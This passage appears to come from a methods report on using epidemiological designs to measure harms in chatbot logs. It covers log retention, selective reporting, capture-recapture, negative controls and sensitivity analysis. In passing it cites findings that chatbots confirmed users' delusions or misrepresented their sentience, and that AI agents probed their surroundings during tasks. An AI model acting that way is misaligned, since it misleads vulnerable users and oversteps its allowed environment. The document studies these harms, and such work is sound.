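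The most troublesome retention rules depend on both a setting and whether the content was flagged. In its business products, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them as violating its usage policy. If those chats also run without memory, a comparison of memory settings has the same problem as the last row of the first table. Under its Safety Retention rule, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, and nothing else changes.

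A rule of this kind can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Suppose an old and a new model are equally dangerous and have equal traffic, and each produces 200 harmful conversations, half of them with zero-retention customers. If the company keeps those customers' flagged conversations for the new model only, the log may hold 200 harmful conversations from the new model and 100 from the old. The company keeps ordinary conversations only from its other customers, in equal numbers for each model. The observed ratio of new-model to old-model harm is therefore 2, although the true ratio is 1.

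Retention also changes over time. During The New York Times's lawsuit, a court order made OpenAI suspend some of its usual deletions for part of 2025. A model in use during those months could have a more complete log than its successor because of the order alone.

Both companies are building systems that monitor conversations without storing them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks that look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and the alerts go to the customer's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this system entered public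 beta in November 2026. An investigator at either company could perhaps count the alerts, but could not read the conversations to confirm them. Confirmation matters because more than half of the judge's flags in the memory log were false alarms.

### Gaps in research datasets

Researchers often exclude some of the conversations that a company has kept. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, conversations by employees, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also dropped every conversation with a file attachment, because their software could not process attachments. They describe their rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

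These exclusions apply to harmful and harmless conversations alike, so a comparison of two models within the slice can be fair. But the slice is poorly suited to studying some exposures, such as system prompts written by outside businesses, which typically reach the models through the API, and the longest contexts, many of which probably come from attached documents.

A log can also keep a record but lack the information a study needs. In a separate experiment on Codex, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of agents working for OpenAI employees, and could sample only from those for which they had the complete state of the code. If an agent's files have since disappeared, its record is still in the log, but nobody can faithfully rerun its task.

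Outside researchers mostly rely on public collections. Two of the best known are *WildChat* (2024), which gave users free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with 25 models. Kireyev used a restricted-access version of WildChat because the public version omits conversations that a moderation system flagged, and those contained most of the variation he needed to study refusals.

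Filtering harmful conversations out of public logs removes many of the cases that a study of harmful outputs needs. If the filter caught the same share of each model's harmful conversations, the loss would depend only on whether a conversation was harmful, not on which model produced it. But when few cases remain, small differences in that share greatly distort comparisons between models. If the filter removes 90% of one model's harmful conversations and 80% of another's, 10% and 20% remain, so two models with the same rate of harmful conversations differ by a factor of 2 in the public data.

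Kireyev notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M records no times, user identifiers or sampling settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's replies are. Users could change the temperature with a slider. If people who wanted more random replies also preferred certain models, temperature would be an unmeasured confounder. Without times, investigators also cannot match conversations by date.

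When logs lack user identifiers, a confidence interval can be too narrow because the analysis can't account for repeated conversations by the same person. WildChat identifies users approximately, by hashed IP addresses. When Kireyev used these to account for repeat users, his standard error for one of the dataset's models became 6.55 times as large. In LMSYS-Chat-1M he could group only near-identical prompts, so an interval from those data might be several times too narrow, with no way to check.

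### What each sampling scheme needs

The theorem for case-base sampling assumes that every conversation has the same chance δ of becoming a control. In an incomplete log, a conversation can become a control only if its record survives, so its chance is δ times its retention probability. If retention varies across conversations, so does this chance. Variation by topic alone causes little error, because the weights depend only on how common memory is within each topic, but variation by memory setting distorts the weights directly.

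To avoid this, the investigator needs a full list of the conversations that started, with the exposure each one had at its first message. The controls can be missing their later turns. Their opening messages may be enough to identify the topic, and the investigator doesn't need to know when the user left. The cases still have to be complete, or at least free of losses that depend on the exposure.

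Risk-set sampling also requires knowing which conversations were still running without harm at each turn. Its sampling condition fails if the chance that a record of one of these conversations survives depends on the exposure or the confounders. If the exposure is sustained over many turns, the investigator also needs each conversation's history up to the turn in question.

Missing end times can make a study meant to compare the danger of individual replies compare whole conversations instead. In the earlier example of personal conversations, memory doubled their length from 10 to 20 turns without changing the danger of any reply, so the hazard ratio was 1. If the log does not show when users left, a harm at turn 15 gets controls from conversations that ended at turn 10. The pooled odds ratio is then (480/160) / (1,200,000/800,000) = 2. This is the risk ratio for whole conversations, but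 the investigator mistakes it for the hazard ratio.

The beginning of a conversation can be missing too. If a storage limit has removed the first weeks of a long thread, the investigator cannot tell whether the user had switched models or whether a harm had already occurred, which would make the thread ineligible.

Anthropic's five-year storage raises a related problem, because it applies only to chats that users start or resume after giving permission. A user who was frightened by a chat may never return to it, so a chat that began before permission is included only if its earlier turns did not drive the user away. Those turns are immortal time, and the investigator should count the chat only from when the user resumed it.

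Sometimes the follow-up is too short to show the outcome. Kireyev wanted to know whether users continued after a refusal, but every WildChat conversation with OpenAI's o1-mini stopped after the model's first reply, so he had to exclude that model. A case-base study of harm in first replies could still have used those conversations.

### Correcting for missing records

If the company records why it kept each conversation, the simplest correction is to discard the cases that were kept only because of a flag. The remaining cases are then subject to the same losses as the base. In the memory log, this would leave about 490 of the 544 cases with memory on and 173 of the 288 with it off, and the ratio would return to 2. With the same 8,320 controls, the 95% interval would be 1.64 to 2.44, compared with 1.69 to 2.37 for the complete log. Removing the bias is worth discarding a fifth of the cases.

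This correction fails when the ordinary losses depend on the harm. Suppose users delete half of the old version's harmful conversations because the replies are obviously bad, but only 20% of the new version's because its errors are subtler. They delete 20% of ordinary conversations under either version. Even if the versions are equally dangerous, the new one appears 1.6 times as dangerous because 80% of its harmful conversations stay in the logs, compared with 50% of the old version's.

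#### Weighting by retention

An investigator who wants to keep all the cases can weight each surviving record by one divided by its retention probability. That probability can be estimated if metadata such as the time, the model and the memory setting remain after a conversation's text is deleted. OpenAI's data policy distinguishes such usage data from the content of prompts and replies. In the memory log, suppose the metadata show that 2.8 million conversations started with memory on, of which 2,520,000 still have their text, and 7.2 million started with it off, of which 4,320,000 do. The retention probabilities are 90% and 60%, so controls get weights of 1/0.9 and 1/0.6. The cases all survived, so they keep a weight of 1, and the ratio is 2 again.

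The weights can correct only for causes of deletion that the metadata record. If people with memory off are especially likely to delete personal conversations, so that 40% of those survive compared with 62.5% of their other conversations, overall retention with memory off is still 60% and the metadata look exactly the same. The adjusted risk ratio is then 0.99 without weights and 1.51 with weights based on memory alone, still well short of 2. The investigator needs to know the topics of the deleted conversations, but the deletions removed that information.

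Low retention also makes the weights large and the estimate unstable, and no weight can represent customers whose retention probability is zero.

#### Bounds

When the retention probabilities are unknown, the investigator can rearrange the formula and try a range of plausible values:

true ratio = observed ratio × (b₁/b₀) / (c₁/c₀).

Suppose ordinary conversations are between one and two times as likely to be retained with memory on as with it off, and that the same ratio for cases is between 0.9 and 1.1. The observed ratio of 1.33 then implies a true ratio between 1.2 and 3.0. Sampling error widens this range to roughly 1.0 to 3.5. The data are still evidence of a harmful effect, but its size remains very uncertain.

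It can be more useful to ask how unevenly logs would have to survive to explain the whole result. For memory to have no effect, the ratio of survival rates with and without memory would have to be a third larger for cases (c₁/c₀) than for other conversations (b₁/b₀). That is hard to believe if the company keeps every flagged case. Kireyev uses the same reasoning for hidden confounders. For six of the 13 estimates in his main analysis, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal within a matched pair to overturn the result.

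The company can narrow the bounds by listing the conversations that start on one day and checking 30 days later which survive. With 10,000 conversations for each memory setting, this would measure b₁ and b₀ to within about one percentage point. It would barely help estimate c₁ and c₀, since the 20,000 conversations would contain only two or three cases on average.

#### Restricting the claim

Another option is to estimate the effect only in the traffic the log covers, as Williams and colleagues do when they describe their filtered slice. This works well if something fixed before the conversation determines which records survive, such as the customer's contract or the user's privacy setting at the first message. "Conversations from users who allowed training" is then an ordinary eligibility rule for the target trial.

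Restricting a study to conversations that nobody deleted is not valid, because users decide what to delete after the exposure and the harm. Privacy settings can cause the same problem if people change them after a bad experience. When a Claude user withdraws permission for training, Anthropic stops using that user's earlier chats for future training. A study that sampled from the chats available for training could therefore lose a conversation because of the harm in it.

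An estimate that is valid for one group of conversations may not apply to others. Kireyev measured how much a refusal by GPT-4o reduced the chance that the user would continue. The reduction was 7.6 percentage points in a general sample of WildChat traffic and 2.9 in a sample enriched with risky conversations, even though both samples involved the same version of the model on the same platform. An effect estimated among users who allow training on their conversations could differ just as much from the effect among users who don't.

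#### Saving counts before deletion

Most of these difficulties would disappear if the company saved daily totals before deleting the text. For the memory study, it could have a model label each conversation's topic, then store the number of conversations each day for each combination of topic and memory setting. That is about 120 numbers a month, none containing anything a user wrote. Investigators could then compare the cases with these totals directly. For an analysis by turn, the company would also have to store how many conversations in each group reached each turn without harm, which is about 2,400 numbers a month for conversations of up to 20 turns.

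With only totals, nobody can later adjust for a confounder that the company did not count, and errors in the topic labels leave some confounding uncorrected. Finer categories help with the first problem but eventually produce cells with one or two people, which may identify those people.

The company could draw case-base controls early, because they do not depend on which conversations later become cases. It could select one conversation in 1,000 as it opens, which would give about 10,000 controls in the memory log. Reviewers could record the controls' characteristics while the text still exists, and the company could then delete the text on the usual schedule. Risk-set controls are harder to draw in advance, because the investigator has to know when each harm occurs.

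OpenAI already has a rule that resembles this design. For some customers whose content it stores encrypted and closed to human review, it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated safety checks. If OpenAI draws that sample at random and records the sampling fraction, the data could support a case-base study, although software would have to confirm the cases.

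## When harms are reported selectively

Investigators sometimes find cases through reports rather than by searching a log. A user may click thumbs-down, complain to the company or sue it. A journalist may write a story, a volunteer may add that story to an incident database, and the law may require the company to notify a regulator. Outside researchers often have only these reports. The *reporting probability* is the chance that the investigator learns of a harmful output, and it can depend on the exposure under study.

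### How a harm becomes a report

| Route | What has to happen | Harms it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | The user dislikes the reply, usually at once | Obvious errors and refusals |
| Complaint | The user blames the chatbot and knows where to write | Harms that users recognise |
| Lawsuit | Someone finds a lawyer and still has the chats | Deaths and severe injuries |
| Press story | A journalist hears of the case and someone agrees to talk | Dramatic and novel events |
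| Incident database | A contributor reads about the case and submits it | Whatever the press covered, mostly in English |
| Mandatory report | The harm meets a legal definition | Catastrophes and security breaches |

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six filters that a harm must pass to enter a public incident database. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to an AI system, record it and disclose it. The database's operators then have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The biases at these filters multiply, so if harms under one exposure are 20% more likely to pass each filter than harms under the other, they are about three times as likely to reach the database (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

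A few people can largely determine what a database contains. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when the framework appeared in 2026, and 84% came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they happen to read about. Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that most people have never heard of such databases and so will not report to them.

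Legal reporting requirements do little to close this gap. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms, and the authorities do not have to publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of developers. These laws would rarely require a company to report that its chatbot had confirmed a user's delusion.

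### A ratio of 6 from an effect of 2

Suppose news stories have linked chatbot memory to delusions. Users with memory on are then quicker to recognise what happened to them, and 30% of the harmful conversations with memory reach the investigator, compared with 10% of those without. Controls still come from the whole log, so in the formula for missing records only the cases are subject to loss:

observed ratio = true ratio × (reporting probability of exposed cases / reporting probability of unexposed cases).

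In the memory log, the investigator would receive 144 of the 480 personal cases with memory on and 16 of the 160 with memory off. The odds ratio for personal topics is (144/16) / (1,200,000/800,000) = 6. It is also 6 for other topics, so adjusting for topic does not help. If memory had no effect, the same reporting rates would still produce an odds ratio of 3.

The error carries over to every figure that depends on the ratio. For example, the estimated share of exposed cases that would not have occurred without memory rises from one half to five sixths.

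A larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong estimate without correcting it. With these reports and plenty of controls, the 95% interval runs from 4.0 to 9.1. With ten times as many reports from a log ten times as large, it would run from 5.3 to 6.8, even further from the true value of 2.

As with missing records, low reporting leaves the ratio unbiased if it is equally low with and without memory.

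### What users rate

Sharma and colleagues studied one of these routes. Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary Claude.ai conversations long enough to show a trend over a year, so they used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which are kept longer. They sampled over 500,000 of these from late 2024 to late 2025 and applied the same classifiers as in their main sample. The share with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

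Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to either model. It happened gradually over several months, not suddenly when the models came out. Conversations on high-risk topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. Signs of vulnerability also became more common. Users may have grown more comfortable disclosing their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings.

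They also suggest that better models could raise the harmful share of rated conversations by making fewer basic mistakes. For example, suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are harmful and 950 are about something else. If a better model cuts the 950 to 475, the harmful share rises from 5% to 9.5%, even though the number of harmful conversations hasn't changed. Dividing by all conversations that month, rated or not, would remove this error, but it would not correct for a change in which people give ratings.

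Thumbs-down reports tend to capture harms that users have noticed, which is a further problem for anyone who collects cases from them. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, and someone whose delusion the assistant has just confirmed may be grateful. Approval was well below average when users had acted, or judged something, in a way that was not true to their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

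Selective reporting can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Suppose that replies which recall a user's history are more convincing, so users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the harmful conversations with memory and 6% of those without. If memory actually doubles the rate of harm, the thumbs-down data would show a ratio of 0.67, and memory would seem to protect users. An investigator who also searches the thumbs-up conversations would avoid this error, but would still miss conversations that users didn't rate.

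### Incident counts and collected cases

The framework for incident monitoring includes a case study of how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users in the United States sought support. The case study shows how much incident counts can differ from risk.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
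| Estimated conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Inadequate replies as a share of the conversations | 60% | 33% |

The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated risk per conversation fell by almost half. These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. The framework gives only a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell. Still, no plausible correction would make the 12 entries a useful sample of 4 million conversations. Only six of them describe individual people, and the others are safety tests or stories that combine many cases.

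Duplicates distort the counts as well. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but removing duplicates and combined stories left only three individual cases. The monitor's software groups articles only if they appear within four days of each other, so later coverage of the same event can add several more entries. If a new model gets more follow-up coverage than an old one, each of its harms may be counted more than once.

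The framework's argument for comparisons over time is that a stable bias cancels out. Bias also cancels out in comparisons between exposures if it is equal for both, but a news story about one feature or model would make it unequal.

Collections of individual cases provide much more detail. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. They recruited participants through a survey, a support group and referrals from journalists, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. All 19 had seen a chatbot misrepresent its sentience or its abilities.

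Epidemiologists call such a collection, which has no controls, a *case series*. The logs average about 20,000 messages per person. Someone who receives 10,000 messages from a chatbot will almost certainly encounter any behaviour that occurs in one message in 1,000, so finding such a behaviour in all 19 users' logs is weak evidence that it contributed to their harm. The share of messages that contain the behaviour is more informative. Chatbots misrepresented their sentience in 21.2% of their messages to these users, but nobody knows the share for equally heavy users who came to no harm.

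Adding controls from a company's log would supply that share but would not remove the selective reporting. A chatbot that claims to be alive makes a better news story than one that agrees too much, and users may be more likely to seek out a support group after such a claim. The cases would then overrepresent these claims even if they had no effect. Moore and colleagues describe their sample as unrepresentative and call for studies that can establish causes. Their logs are still useful for deciding which exposures to study and for testing whether a judge detects real cases.

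Health records are another source of cases, and Reiter considers them probably the best way to get representative data. He cites a Danish study that searched psychiatric notes and found 38 patients whom chatbot use had harmed, for example by consolidating their delusions. Such a search can find patients who don't know about incident databases, but it misses anyone outside psychiatric care and anyone whose clinician didn't record their chatbot use. The notes are also unlikely to record whether the chatbot's memory was on.

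### Late reports and bursts of publicity

Risk-set sampling requires knowing when each harm occurred, but a report may give only the date it was made. Press reports can appear days, months or years after the event.

Suppose a new model version is as dangerous as the old one and handles 20% of conversations in March and 80% in June. If users report March's harms in June and the investigator draws controls from June, the odds ratio is (20/80) / (80/20), or about 0.06, so the new version appears to prevent nearly all harm. If the investigator instead records which version each person was using in June, for both cases and controls, harms that occurred under the old version are attributed to the new one for everyone who has since switched. This hides any real difference between the two versions.

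The remedy is to find the conversation in the log and use the time of the first harmful reply, which may not be the reply that the user complained about. If the user has deleted the conversation, or the complaint does not identify it, the investigator has to rely on the user's memory. *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* notes that people round such times, so drug reactions after six days and after eight may both be reported as "one week". Rounding to the nearest week could put a harm on the wrong side of a model release.

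Publicity creates a different problem. Drug-safety researchers call the increase in reports after media attention or an official warning *notoriety bias*. They have also described a peak in reports during the first 18 months after a drug's approval, known as the Weber effect. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, caution that not every drug shows this peak and that recent studies have found notoriety less important than researchers once thought. A model release could produce a similar burst. In the following example, both versions are equally dangerous, and press coverage after the release raises the reporting probability from 10% to 30% for both:

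| Month | Version | Conversations | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Old | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| After release | Old | 5,000,000 | 500 | 150 |
| After release | New | 5,000,000 | 500 | 150 |

Pooling the two months gives an odds ratio of (150/250) / (5/15) = 1.8. Comparing cases only with controls from the month of the harm gives the correct ratio of 1, because the coverage affected reporting for both versions equally that month. But if the coverage is about the new version alone, the reporting rate for the old version stays at 10%. The second month then has 150 reports about the new version and 50 about the old, a ratio of 3, and matching on the date cannot correct it.

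### Measuring who reports

The most direct remedy is to measure the reporting probabilities by searching a random part of the log for harms and checking which of them were also reported. Statisticians call a random sample used this way an *anchor stream*. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, apply the method to a cancer registry in Georgia, where hospitals had been reporting recurrences of breast cancer. Staff reviewed the medical records of 200 randomly chosen patients to help estimate the total number of recurrences.

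For the memory log, suppose the investigator audits a random quarter of all conversations and the audit finds every harm in them:

| | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the whole log | 163.2 | 28.8 |
| Harms found by the audit | 136 | 72 |
| Audit finds that users had reported | 40.8 | 7.2 |
| Audit finds that nobody had reported | 95.2 | 64.8 |

The audit shows that users reported 30% of the harms with memory on and 10% of those with it off. To estimate the total, the investigator counts every report once and scales up only the unreported harms:

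total harms = all reports + unreported harms in the audit / share of the log audited.

This gives 163.2 + 95.2/0.25 = 544 with memory on and 28.8 + 64.8/0.25 = 288 with it off, which are the true totals. Repeating the calculation within each topic brings the risk ratio back to 2.

The reports add little here, since multiplying the audit's finds by four would give the same totals on average without them. They reduce the standard error from about 40 to 34 with memory on, and only from 29 to 28 with it off. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) notes that a random sample is valid on its own but often finds few cases, so reports help more when people report a large share of the harms. The audit is also a useful check on the route, because the investigator may be able to apply the measured probabilities to later reports if reporting habits have not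 changed.

The audit has to be large, because a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain only about eight cases. Auditing a quarter of the log means running 2.5 million conversations through a judge and then confirming the cases, which outsiders can rarely do. An audit also misses harms that leave no trace in the conversation, such as a hospital stay weeks later, so the same definition of harm has to apply to the reports and to the cases the audit finds.

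*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) advises drawing the random sample after voluntary reporting has closed, so that sampling doesn't affect who comes forward. If a company contacted users about audited conversations while it was still accepting complaints, this might prompt some of them to complain.

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

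*Capture-recapture* estimates how many harms both sources missed from the overlap between them. Biologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Suppose users report 200 harms, and a judge, followed by readers, finds 300, of which 30 are on both lists. The judge's search found 30 of the 200 reported harms, or 15%. If it was equally good at finding unreported ones, its 300 finds are 15% of the total:

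total ≈ 200 × 300 / 30 = 2,000.

A version that corrects for small samples gives about 1,950, with a standard error of about 300.

The result depends on the two sources being independent, so that a report makes it neither more nor less likely that the judge finds the same harm. Doerfler and colleagues note that this is often difficult to achieve. Drawing one source at random, without regard to the other, guarantees independence, as in the audit above. Having a judge search the whole log does not guarantee it if the judge detects only some kinds of harm.

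For example, suppose that 1,000 of the 2,000 harms are blatant and 1,000 are subtle. Users report 18% of the blatant harms and 2% of the subtle ones, and the judge finds 27% and 3%. The lists still contain 200 and 300 harms, but about 49 now appear on both, so the estimated total falls to roughly 1,220. The estimate can also be too high. Users give a thumbs-down to replies they dislike, while a judge may be best at spotting emphatic agreement, which users like, so too few harms would appear on both lists. Failing to link complaints to conversations also reduces the overlap. If the investigator recognises only 20 of the 30 shared harms, the estimate rises to 3,000.

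Comparing exposures requires a separate estimate of total harms for each. If dependence between the sources makes both totals wrong by the same factor, the risk ratio is still correct. But if 20 harms appear in both sources under one exposure and 10 under the other, the ratio of the two totals is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

### Comparing complaints with other complaints

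If users with memory on complain more about everything, other complaints can serve as controls. Drug-safety researchers do this with databases of suspected side effects, which do not record how many people took each drug. They calculate a *reporting odds ratio*, which here divides the odds of memory among reports of the harm by the odds of memory among all other reports. For personal conversations, the counts might be:

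| Complaint | Memory on | Memory off |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant confirmed a delusion | 144 | 16 |
| Anything else | 360 | 80 |

The ratio is (144/16) / (360/80) = 2. The tripled reporting affects both rows, so it cancels out. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.1 to 3.5, mainly because there are only 16 reports of the harm with memory off.

This works only if memory does not affect the other complaints. *Case-case analysis of enteric diseases with routine surveillance data* discusses the same condition for studies that compare patients with one gut infection to patients with another. The effect looks too small if the exposure also causes the comparison disease, and too large if it prevents that disease. If memory doubled all other problems, there would be 720 other complaints with memory on and the ratio would fall to 1.

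Large numbers of unrelated reports can also hide an effect. Drug-safety researchers call this *masking*. If a fault in the memory feature produced another 1,440 complaints from users with memory on, the ratio would fall to (144/16) / (1,800/80) = 0.4. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without the reports suspected of masking.

A control group chosen to correct one bias can introduce another. *Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) describes an example from a dispute about oestrogen therapy and cancer of the womb lining. In 1978, two researchers suspected that doctors were detecting more cancers in women who took oestrogen. To make detection equal, they studied only women who had undergone a diagnostic procedure, and the odds ratio fell from 11.98 to 2.30. But oestrogen can cause the symptoms that lead to the procedure even in women without cancer,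 so this choice also biased the comparison. Studying only users who complained to the company could create a similar bias if users with memory on have more reasons to contact it, such as complaints about memory itself.

Drug-safety researchers also disagree about what a reporting odds ratio measures. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) treats reports as a case-control study, in which suitable controls would allow an estimate of relative risk. Cutroneo and colleagues maintain that these ratios cannot measure risk and should be used only to flag drug-event combinations for closer study. They cite comparisons with other kinds of study that found weak to moderate correlations between reporting ratios and relative risks. The algebra supports the 2004 paper's position, but someone who has only the reports cannot check whether its conditions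 hold. A company can at least compare complaints with its log, but Cutroneo and colleagues' caution is the better guide for an outsider with an incident database.

### A harm that the exposure cannot affect

The investigator can use a single problem that memory could not plausibly cause or prevent, called a *negative control*, instead of all other complaints. Voice playback failures might qualify. Suppose users report 90 failures in personal conversations with memory on and 20 with it off. Relative to the log, the ratio is (90/20) / (1,200,000/800,000) = 3. Since memory has no effect on playback, something else must explain this ratio, such as more frequent reporting. Dividing the ratio for delusions by the ratio for playback gives 6/3 = 2.

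The division is correct only if memory raises reporting by the same factor for both problems. Nearly anyone can notice that the sound has stopped, but they may need a news story to recognise that a chatbot reinforced a delusion. If the story triples reports of delusions with memory on but leaves playback reports unchanged, the negative control gives a ratio of 1 and the investigator keeps the wrong answer of 6.

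A closer match would be the same harm in a user's first conversation, when memory may be on but there are no stored notes to retrieve. If reports of confirmed delusions in first conversations are still three times as common with memory on, after adjusting for topic, the notes cannot be responsible for that difference. This comparison would detect the effect of a news story that makes people with memory on more likely to complain. It would miss any difference in reporting that develops only after months of use, and first conversations may provide very few cases.

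Negative controls also reflect some confounding. If people who switch memory on use the voice feature more, they will have more playback failures. Dividing by the resulting ratio would then correct for a difference unrelated to delusions.

### Bounds on the effect

When none of these measurements is possible, the investigator can still bound the true ratio, as for missing records. If harms with memory on are between one and four times as likely to be reported as harms with memory off, an observed ratio of 6 implies a true ratio between 1.5 and 6. Memory would have no effect only if harms with memory on were six times as likely to be reported.

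Under some conditions, we can even tell the direction of the error. According to *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016), the observed odds ratio is no higher than the true one if the exposure and the harm both make selection more likely and do not reinforce each other's effect on selection. The memory example does not meet these conditions, because memory triples a case's chance of being selected but does not change a control's. The observed ratio is therefore too high.

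Smith and VanderWeele give a more general bound on selection bias from an unmeasured factor. They apply it to a Brazilian study of Zika infection in pregnancy and microcephaly, an abnormally small head at birth. The study found an odds ratio of 73.1 but missed pregnancies that ended early. If access to medical care doubled or halved the risk of microcephaly and was moderately related to which pregnancies continued, the bias could be at most a factor of 1.51, which leaves an odds ratio of at least 48.4. The bound assumes that selection is independent of the outcome once the exposure and the unmeasured factor are known. It would not apply if a news story directly prompted users with memory on to report a delusion, because the harm itself would then affect who enters the study.

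A partial audit can set a simpler limit on the bias from selective reporting, because no reporting probability can exceed 100%. If the audit shows that users report at least 20% of the harms with memory off, harms with memory on can be at most five times as likely to be reported, so an observed ratio of 6 implies a true ratio of at least 1.2. If users report 10%, as in the memory example, harms with memory on can be up to ten times as likely to be reported, and the true ratio could be as low as 0.6.

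## Checking whether the condition caused the harm

The memory log was built so that topic is the only confounder. In a real log, people with different purposes use different settings, and the investigator can never be sure that they have measured every purpose that matters. Careful sampling does not remove this confounding, because even a perfect sample reproduces what is in the whole log. The investigator can still calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. Better evidence comes from conversations where the condition was assigned at random, or from regenerating the replies with the condition changed.

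### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

One possible hidden confounder, as noted earlier, is loneliness. Let a be how many times as common loneliness is with memory on as with it off, and b how many times as risky a lonely person's conversation is as anyone else's. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that

true ratio ≥ observed ratio / [a × b / (a + b − 1)].

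If a and b are both 3, the divisor is 9/5 = 1.8, so an observed ratio of 2 means a true ratio of at least 1.11. The true ratio could be higher. For example, if 60% of people with memory on and 20% of people with it off were lonely, a would still be 3, but the true ratio would be 1.27.

The *E-value* is the strength that both associations would need, if they were equally strong, to explain away an observed ratio R completely:

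E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For a ratio of 2, the E-value is 3.41. If one association is weaker than that, the other has to be stronger to explain away the whole ratio. For example, if loneliness were 2.5 times as common with memory on, it would have to multiply the risk by six. Much weaker confounding could still shrink the effect, since two associations of 2 can reduce a ratio of 2 to 1.5. With ten controls per case, the lower end of the confidence interval was 1.69, which has an E-value of 2.77.

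We can judge whether an E-value of 3.41 is large by comparing it with a measured confounder, such as topic. In the memory log, personal topics are 3.9 times as common with memory on as with it off, and ten times as risky as other topics. By Ding and VanderWeele's formula, a hidden confounder that strong could explain a ratio as high as 3. The E-value is therefore not very reassuring here, because a hidden confounder weaker than topic could explain the observed ratio.

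The formula accounts only for confounding, so mislabelled cases and missing records need separate checks. Ding and VanderWeele also qualify the phrase "without assumptions" in their title, since claiming that a and b are at most 3 is itself an assumption. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives bounds that can be tighter and require one fewer parameter.

When the harm is common, the odds ratio has to be converted before calculating the E-value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking its square root if the outcome occurs in 15% or more of units. In Jiang and Colditz's cohort, agents probed in 18% of tasks, and the odds ratio for curiosity was 1.96. Its square root is 1.4, which gives an E-value of 2.15. With the same conversion, the lower end of the odds ratio's interval, 1.08, gives an E-value of only 1.24. An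 agent's initial plan to survey its surroundings could easily be related that strongly to both curiosity and probing.

For matched pairs, researchers often report *Rosenbaum's Γ* (gamma) instead. If matching has removed all confounding, both conversations in a pair have the same odds of having memory on. Γ is the largest factor by which a hidden confounder might make those odds differ. If memory had no effect, the case would be the exposed member in at most Γ/(1 + Γ) of the discordant pairs. In the memory log, the case was the exposed member in 243 of 365 discordant pairs. At Γ = 1.6, the limit is 61.5%, or about 225 pairs, and 243 is significantly above that at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Once Γ exceeds about 1.65, hidden confounding and chance together could explain the result.

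*An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) gives a formula for interpreting Γ. If a hidden factor multiplies the odds of exposure by Λ and the odds of the worse outcome by Δ, Γ = (ΛΔ + 1)/(Λ + Δ). A factor that triples both odds gives a Γ of about 1.67, slightly more than the memory result withstands. For comparison, *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* (2017) cites Rosenbaum's finding that the link between heavy smoking and death from lung cancer withstands a Γ of about 6.

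The Γ analysis assumes that the hidden confounder accounts for as much of the result as Γ allows in every pair. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (2026) relaxes this worst-case assumption, so results hold at a larger Γ, but the investigator has to justify how far to relax it.

### When the direction of confounding is known

Sometimes an investigator has no idea how strong the hidden confounding is but can defend a claim about its direction. Jun and Lee (2021), in *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions*, make two such claims. Applied to memory, they are:

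- Memory never prevents a harm that would have occurred without it.
- Under either setting, the conversations that had memory on would have gone wrong at least as often as the ones that had it off.

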